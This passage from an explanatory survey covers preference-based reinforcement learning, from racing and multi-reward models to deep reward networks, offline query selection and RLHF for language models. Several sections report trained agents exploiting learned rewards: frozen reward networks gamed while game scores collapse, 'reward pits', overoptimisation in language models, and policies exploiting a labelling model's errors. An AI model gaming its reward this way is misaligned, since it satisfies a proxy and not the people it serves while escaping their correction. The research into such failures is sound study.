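Researchers often discourage ties because a preference is easier to use. In *Residual Reward Models*, volunteers could press the space bar if two clips seemed equally good, but the researchers asked them to avoid doing so and offered the displayed reward totals as a tiebreaker. Volunteers who followed the totals were reporting the hidden reward rather than their own opinion.

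Incomparable runs are a bigger problem. A tie does no harm to a learner that keeps only the best trajectory so far, because the two runs are equally good. But if the expert can't rank two runs, keeping only one can leave the learner with a worse run than one it discarded, even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose she judges coffee runs by how little they spill and how far they stay from her face, and prefers one run to another only if it is better on both.

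| Run | No spilling | Distance from face |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 5 |
| S | 1 | 4 |

The learner starts with Q as its best run and asks the expert to compare it with P. She can't rank them but has to pick one, and she picks P. The learner drops Q and asks her to compare P with S. She can't rank these two either, and picks S. The learner's best run is now S, which is worse than Q in both respects. Keeping both Q and P would have prevented this, because the expert would have ranked S below Q.

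Preference-based racing avoids relying on a single best run by comparing policies over many runs. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning: Evolutionary Direct Policy Search using a Preference-based Racing Algorithm*, use it to select the best few policies from each generation of an evolutionary search. The learner runs two policies $n$ times each and compares every run of the first with every run of the second. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and an incomparable pair as ½. The average of these values is the first policy's score, and the true score lies within

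$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/c)}{2n}}$$

of the average, except with probability $c$. Suppose the first policy wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, loses 20 per cent, and the rest are incomparable. Its score is 0.7. With $n=50$ and $c=0.05$, the margin is 0.19, so the true score is almost certainly above one half and the first policy is better. The race stops running a policy as soon as it is clear whether it belongs among the best few. When a race involves many policies, the intervals have to be wider so that all of them hold at once.

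The winners are the policies that beat the largest number of others. This rule still works if the preferences form a cycle, like the one among the three policies in the previous section. In that case, there is a smallest group of policies whose members each beat every policy outside it, which social choice theorists call the Smith set. If the race selects enough policies, the selected policies will include the whole Smith set with high probability.

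Racing would take far too much of a human expert's time, however. Fifty runs of each policy make 2,500 comparisons per pair of policies. In tests with ten options on artificial data, the races drew up to 3,000 samples, or 300 per option, which makes up to 90,000 comparisons per pair. The method therefore suits tasks where a rule can compare the outcomes automatically, such as a medical simulation. Also, because incomparable pairs count as ½, two policies that the expert can never rank get the same score against each other as two equally good policies, and extra runs would not distinguish the two cases.

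### Inferring several rewards

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as information. Their expert can give four answers: the first run is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or she can't compare them. The model assumes that she judges each run by $d$ separate rewards, such as speed and safety for a car. If $z_1,\dots,z_d$ are the differences between the two runs on these rewards, each answer gets a score:

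$$h_{\succ}=\tfrac12\sum_j z_j,\qquad h_{\prec}=-\tfrac12\sum_j z_j,\qquad h_{\sim}=\alpha,\qquad h_{\perp}=\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\operatorname{sd}(z)+\beta$$

The probability of an answer is proportional to $e^h$. The standard deviation $\operatorname{sd}(z)$ is large when one run is much better on some rewards and much worse on others. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the expert calls runs equal or incomparable, and $\gamma$ how strongly she reacts to conflict. For two rewards, with $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1$, the model gives these probabilities:

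| Differences on the two rewards | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| 3 and 1 | 56% | 1% | 12% | 31% |
| 3 and −3 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |

A model with a single reward would treat the last two rows alike if it simply added up the differences, because both sum to zero. Here the learner can distinguish a case where the expert sees a conflict from one where the expert sees no difference.

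Fitting this model is harder than fitting a single reward. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more rewards, no model that gives sensible answers in clear-cut cases can have a convex loss, so the software may find only a locally optimal solution. Their error bound for such solutions gets worse the more often the expert answers "incomparable". They describe an efficient way to find the best overall fit for two rewards, but it doesn't extend easily to three.

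The answers also don't fully determine the separate rewards, but they do determine the sum, so the learner can always find the policy that is best when all the rewards count equally. With two rewards, it can also recover each one, but not which is which or how strong the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the answers equally well. For example, differences of 3, 0 and 0 have the same sum and spread as differences of 2, 2 and −1. The model therefore predicts the same answers for both, even though the first run is at least as good on every reward in the first case and worse on one in the second.

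Someone also has to decide in advance how many rewards there are and explain to the expert what they represent. Drago and colleagues assume that she answers "incomparable" only because these rewards conflict. If she does so because the video was unclear or she was tired, the learner will infer conflicts that don't exist. Even a learner that recovers both rewards perfectly ends up with a range of policies, from cautious to fast, with none better than the others on both rewards. Unless the expert is happy to weight the rewards equally, she still has to choose a policy, although she has already said that she can't rank such runs.

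## What changes when the reward is a neural network?

The four-step cycle scores a run with a weighted sum of features that somebody has to choose or generate in advance. A neural network can start from raw observations, such as joint angles or the pixels of a game screen, and learn its own features from the expert's answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such networks to train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and agents that play Atari games. They still fitted a reward to comparisons and trained a policy on it, but changed most of the other steps.

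### Short clips and three networks

The learner has one policy and, in most of the experiments, three reward networks. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment and learns to earn more of the reward that the networks predict on average.
2. The learner cuts clips of one or two seconds from the policy's runs and sends selected pairs to a person.
3. The learner refits the networks to the answers.

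No process waits for the others, so the person can keep answering while the policy trains. In the version in Wirth's thesis, a single round could take half an hour.

The predicted reward of a clip $\sigma$ is the sum of the predictions for its steps. The predicted chance that the person prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{0.9}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}+0.05,\qquad \hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(o_t,a_t)$$

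where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, adjusted for a person who answers at random one time in ten. Without the adjustment, a mistake about two clips whose rewards differ by 10 would have a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and a single slip could badly distort the reward. With it, the probability never falls below 5 per cent.

Sampling many thousands of plausible weight vectors, as the Bayesian version of the cycle does, is impractical for a neural network, so the learner uses the three networks as a rough substitute. Each one learns from its own random resample of the answers, and the learner asks about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. A network can also memorise a few hundred answers. To prevent this, the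 learner holds back about 37 per cent of the answers for each network and adjusts the penalty on large weights according to how well the network predicts the held-back answers.

Clips also ease the credit assignment problem, because a two-second clip contains only a few moments that could have decided the expert's answer. Single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks. Longer clips gave the learner more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip. For longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to length, so Christiano and colleagues used the shortest clips in that range.

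The learner no longer keeps a best-so-far trajectory. Clips usually begin in different situations, and a rater may prefer a clip of a robot already running to one of a robot getting to its feet, whichever policy is better. Christiano and colleagues relied on the raters to allow for this. They told those judging the Atari games to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and consider only what happened in the clip. Without a best run to compare against, the learner can't use a query to test directly whether its policy has improved, but a wrong answer also can't make it discard its best run.

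The robots' policy updates still had a cap on relative entropy, as in the four-step cycle. But Christiano and colleagues found that such a cap can leave too little exploration when the reward keeps changing, so they adjusted a bonus for randomness.

### Seven hundred answers for a robot, 5,500 for a game

In the first experiments, the learner was not given the benchmark's reward, which was used only to measure the results. On eight simulated robot tasks, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 answers from a program. After 1,400 answers, it did slightly better, possibly because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

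People also answered 700 queries per task. Contractors answered most of them, and one of the researchers answered those for two tasks. Depending on the task, a human answer was 50% to 100% as useful as a simulated one. But on the four-legged "ant", human answers worked clearly better than simulated ones, because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

Each of the seven Atari games used 5,500 human answers. Agents trained on these typically did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of answers simulated by a program, and often matched agents trained on 40 per cent fewer simulated answers. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned better than one trained on the game's score. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips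 of that game are confusing. The human results come from a single run per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The method also worked for behaviour that had no existing reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which the researchers gave in less than an hour.

### The price of doing without chosen features

Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had in 2012 and 2014, but used less than ten times as much human time. Using clips made each comparison faster. Contractors took three to five seconds per query, so 700 queries took 35 to 58 minutes. The 2016 bicycle task took roughly nine minutes for 26 queries, so the contractors answered 27 times as many queries in four to seven times as long.

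Only part of this increase comes from giving up hand-chosen features. The new tasks were harder, and the query budgets were set in advance, so some tasks may have needed fewer queries than they were given. On the other hand, the true rewards in the robot tasks were simple quadratic functions of the robot's measurements. A simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, and it might have needed fewer queries. They chose the network so that the same method could handle tasks where nobody knows the form of the reward.

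They also compared the cost of human answers with the cost of computing. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, and the accompanying day of computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of queries much further would save little. That holds for contractors who need only a few sentences of instruction. If the only person who can judge is a surgeon, or the one patient a care robot will serve, each answer costs far more.

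### Why the questions have to continue

Christiano and colleagues tested a learner that asked all its questions at the start of training. The learned reward was then based only on the behaviour of an unskilled agent, and maximising it sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they kept up endless rallies.

A reward network can also fail after its training is finished. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took the reward network from their most successful run on each of nine games, trained on up to 6,800 simulated answers. They froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent should have had an easier task, because its reward was accurate from the beginning. But it did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward was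 still being trained, and it did much worse in three, where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

The frozen network was trained on clips of one agent's development. A new agent develops differently and reaches situations that none of those clips covered, where the network's predictions are little more than guesses. Some of these predictions are too high, and the policy learns to exploit them because it is trained to maximise predicted reward. With continued querying, such behaviour soon appears in the clips, the expert rejects it, and further training corrects the prediction. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the reward was frozen. Even with continued queries, the score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the expert's answers were wrong.

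The expert therefore has to stay available throughout training, although the questions become rarer. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the answers before training, then gradually asked less often, reaching half the initial rate after two million steps. For the games, they kept only the latest 3,000 answers so the reward would fit the agent's current behaviour.

In some of the games Ibarz and colleagues tested, people tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips where the agent headed in a promising direction. This produced "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating a fruitless movement. Simulated answers were more effective than human ones overall, so results with simulated experts may understate how many queries people would need.

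### Getting the count down

Early attempts to save queries concentrated on making better use of the robot's own time. Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 answers with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. *PEBBLE* (2021) has the robot practise before the first query, with a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited:

$$r(s)=\log \lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

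Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest recorded state. The first pairs the expert sees then show varied movements instead of random twitching. After each refit, the learner also recomputes the rewards of all its stored steps, as Wirth and colleagues did in 2016. Christiano and colleagues had updated the policy only from fresh runs. *SURF* (2022) also trains the reward network on altered versions of the judged clips, and on the network's own labels for new pairs when its predictions are confident enough.

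*SENIOR* (2025) returns to the choice of queries. Its rule favours clips in which the robot's hand moves a lot, and pairs in which it moves in different directions. Such pairs should be easy for people to judge, but the experiments don't test this because a program answered all the queries. On a door-locking task, the best version succeeded nearly every time after 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Its performance dropped sharply when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong. The rule also brings back some hand-chosen knowledge, because a person had to decide that the hand's position is what matters.

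| Source | Task | Queries | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | backflip | 900 | the researchers | repeated backflips |
| *PEBBLE* | backflip | 50 | the researchers | a backflip |
| *PEBBLE* | three walking and running robots | 1,400 | a program | as good as with the true reward |
| *SENIOR* | six robot-arm tasks | 250 or 1,000 per task | a program | 97% average success |
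| *LEMUR* (2026) | two ways of running | 200 per person | two of the researchers | two clearly different gaits |

Teaching a backflip went from 900 queries to 50, but in both cases the researchers were teaching their own system and judged the result by watching it. In the *LEMUR* experiment, two people each spent less than half an hour answering queries, one aiming for fast running and the other for calm, low-effort movement. Both knew the task and the method well, so the researchers say the experiment shows only that the method can work with real people's answers. Most of the evidence for the larger gains from new selection rules still comes from programs that answer from a known reward.

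Simple tasks need far fewer queries, even with a neural network. *PB$^2$* (2025) tests learners on steering a point through a plane or a maze with only 4 to 20 queries. As before, a program answered the queries, choosing at random when two clips were nearly equal.

### When the learner can't try anything new

All these learners correct their reward by trying new behaviour and asking the expert about it. Sometimes a learner cannot try new behaviour, for example when each run is a patient's treatment. It must then choose its queries and learn its policy from a fixed set of recorded runs.

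*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) was the first paper to set out this problem. Its learner picks pairs of recorded clips on which its reward networks disagree, fits the reward to the expert's answers, and labels every recorded step with that reward. It then trains a policy without any further runs. In a simple maze, a policy trained from 15 simulated answers did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The learner can also combine pieces of different recordings. In one experiment, it learned to circle a maze although no recording contained a full circle.

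Six volunteers also taught the system. With their answers, the best version scored 122.6 in a maze, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. But each volunteer first answered 100 random queries, and the learner then picked the useful ones from that set. The study therefore shows that the system can learn from people's answers, but not that choosing queries saved the volunteers any effort.

Shin and colleagues also found that on many standard benchmark datasets, replacing all rewards with zero or a constant produced a policy about as good as one trained with the true reward. If most recorded runs are good, a learner that stays close to them does well even if its reward estimate is wrong. High scores on such datasets are therefore weak evidence that the learner has learned the expert's preferences.

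Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose just ten queries from the recordings. Their learner trains several reward networks and, for each, a value network $V$ that estimates the long-term reward. It then picks the pair of runs that maximises

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

for some pair of value networks $i$ and $j$. Suppose one network values two coffee runs at 10 and 5, and the other values them at 4 and 8. The first prefers run one by 5 points, the second prefers run two by 4, and the formula gives 9. If the values were 10 and 9 for one network and 4 and 3 for the other, the networks would disagree about how good both runs are but agree on which is better, and by how much. The formula would give zero. The rule thus ignores uncertainty that has no bearing on the choice between the two runs. Retraining the networks after every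 answer takes time, so the expert has to wait between queries.

The learner can't test its final policy before using it, so it also has to guard against overestimates. It lowers the discount factor where the value networks disagree most, and factors of 0.7 to 0.8 worked well. A reward error can grow a hundredfold with a discount factor of 0.99 but only fivefold with 0.8, by the error bound from the section on selection rules.

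With ten queries, this method scored best on eight of ten robot-arm tasks. The new rule for choosing queries contributed a lot. On a sweeping task, with the rest of the method unchanged, the score was 79 with the new rule, 29 with random queries and 18 with queries chosen by disagreement.

Yang and colleagues also ran the zero-reward test. A learner with a reward of zero everywhere scored 29 on the sweeping task, so the ten answers clearly helped. On a pushing task it scored 57.5, against 59.1 for the full method, so the answers added almost nothing there. The method of Shin and colleagues scored only 10.6 on the pushing task with ten queries, so a reward fitted to a few poorly chosen answers can apparently be worse than a reward of zero.

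The other option is to build a simulator from the recordings and ask about runs that never happened. The method in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), called Sim-OPRL, does this in four steps:

1. Train several models of the environment on the recorded runs, and several reward networks on the answers so far.
2. For each reward network, find the policy that would do best in the simulator, with a penalty for entering situations where the environment models disagree.
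3. Among these policies, find the two whose simulated runs would leave the reward networks most divided about which is better.
4. Simulate a run of each and ask the expert to compare them.

The learner is optimistic about rewards, because any policy that might be the best is worth asking about, but pessimistic about the environment, because a query about a run that could never happen is wasted. The table shows the average number of queries, over six experiments, that the learner needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the same figure for a method that can try out new behaviour in the actual environment.

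| Task | Recorded runs, by disagreement | Simulated runs | New runs in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four connected rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treatment of sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In the sepsis task, itself a simulation, the learned simulator cuts the number of queries by almost two thirds, to 225. At 20 seconds each, these would still take a doctor an hour and a quarter, and comparing two courses of treatment probably takes longer than 20 seconds. If the learner could try new treatments instead of relying on fixed data, it would need two thirds fewer queries still.

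A better simulator also reduces the number of questions. If the policy may fall short of the best by $\varepsilon$, and errors in the simulator alone account for $\varepsilon_T$, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2}$$

If the learner is allowed to lose at most 20 points and simulator error accounts for 10 of them, it must ask the expert four times as many questions as it would with a perfect simulator. If simulator error accounts for all 20, no number of answers is enough.

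### Which parts survive in language models?

Much the same loop can train a language model. The prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and the finished response is the trajectory. The rater compares two complete responses to the same prompt, so both trajectories again start in the same state and the rater sees how each one ends. The usual method fits a reward network to the rater's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, then trains the language model to earn a higher predicted reward.

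The reward network normally starts as a copy of a language model already trained on a lot of text, so it has useful features before the first comparison, whereas the Atari networks had to learn theirs from the expert's answers. It typically gives one score to the whole response, and the policy update must divide the credit among the tokens. Training still limits relative entropy, though developers usually measure it from one fixed earlier model. Training does not keep a best-so-far response, because a good answer to one prompt can't serve as a standard for another.

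Continued querying is the step most often missing. Developers can instead collect a large set of comparisons, fit the reward once, and train against it. This is easier to organise, but it recreates the conditions under which the Atari agents exploited their frozen rewards. Yang and colleagues treat such overoptimisation of learned rewards as a well-known problem.

Querying during training lets raters correct the reward, but the number of answers needed still depends on which responses they see. When one response is obviously better, nearly every rater picks it, and the answer reveals little about how much better it is. In the theory behind Sim-OPRL, a factor $\kappa$ captures this, and the guaranteed quality of the policy gets worse as it grows. For the Bradley–Terry model, if the rewards of two responses can differ by up to $R$, it is

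$$\kappa=e^{R}+2+e^{-R}$$

This is about 10 for $R=2$, 150 for $R=5$, and 22,000 for $R=10$. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* adds a bonus for uncertain responses, which makes the number of samples needed grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the range of the rewards. This is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't show how many human answers a developer would save in practice.

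### Letting a model answer

A trained model can also provide the comparisons in place of the expert. According to *MAPL* (2026), this has produced impressive results for robot arms, but researchers have tried it less for walking robots, which have to balance several goals at once. MAPL's method combines several pretrained raters, each of which scores one aspect, such as speed, stability or smoothness. A person no longer has to compare clips but still has to decide which aspects count, much as the designer of the coffee task had to choose features.

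Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep a few answers from the expert and use a model to extend them to thousands of other pairs. A network trained on videos of everyday human activity turns each clip into a vector. The learner then matches the unjudged clips to the judged ones so that the total distance between matched vectors is small. Each match has a weight $\mu$. If the expert preferred clip $W$ to clip $L$, the evidence that she would also prefer $u$ to $v$ is

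$$\mu_{Wu}\,\mu_{Lv}-\mu_{Wv}\,\mu_{Lu}$$

Suppose these are the only four clips, and $W$ matches $u$ with weight 0.4 and $v$ with 0.1, while $L$ matches $u$ with 0.1 and $v$ with 0.4. The difference is $0.16-0.01=0.15$, or 0.6 on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. The learner adds up this evidence over all judged pairs and discards labels with low scores. A stricter cut-off leaves fewer but more accurate labels.

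The extra labels greatly reduce the number of answers the learner needs. Without them, the same kind of learner needed 50 to 100 answers to match the true reward on locomotion tasks and about 1,000 on robot-arm tasks. With them, ten answers gave an average score of 92.8 on the locomotion tasks, compared with 93.6 for the true reward, and 67.6 on the arm tasks, compared with 71.0. A program gave the ten answers on all but one of the eight datasets. All the learners started from recorded runs, so the ten answers are not directly comparable with the 700 that Christiano and colleagues used to train robots from scratch.

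Luu and colleagues also trained a learner whose extra labels came from the true reward, which shows how much errors in the inferred labels lower scores. The errors did not lower scores on the locomotion tasks. On the four arm tasks, the learner with true labels averaged 73.1, calculated from its score on each task (the paper's table gives 80.1), so the errors lowered the average by about five points.

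Letting the reward network label its own clips, as *SURF* does, was riskier. With ten answers, it raised the average on the arm tasks from 31 to 51 but lowered it on the locomotion tasks from 65 to 60. On one dataset of a hopping robot, the score fell from 36.5 to 9.3. Luu and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which the network trains on its own wrong labels and becomes more confident in them. The video model avoids this feedback loop because its labels don't depend on the reward network.

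They also tried their method on a real robot arm. After five comparisons from a person, the arm lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 without the inferred labels. After ten comparisons, it opened a drawer in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 without the labels. With so few attempts, these differences could be due to chance. For each task, someone had also used a keyboard to steer the arm through 50 demonstrations, which must have taken far longer than the comparisons.

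A model's mistakes can also be harder to correct than a person's occasional slips. If the video model can't distinguish a firm grip from a loose one, it will mislabel every pair that differs only in grip, and repeating the query won't help. Continued querying protects against exploitation only if the rater detects the bad behaviour when it appears. A policy that learns to exploit an error like this will keep getting favourable labels until a person checks its behaviour.
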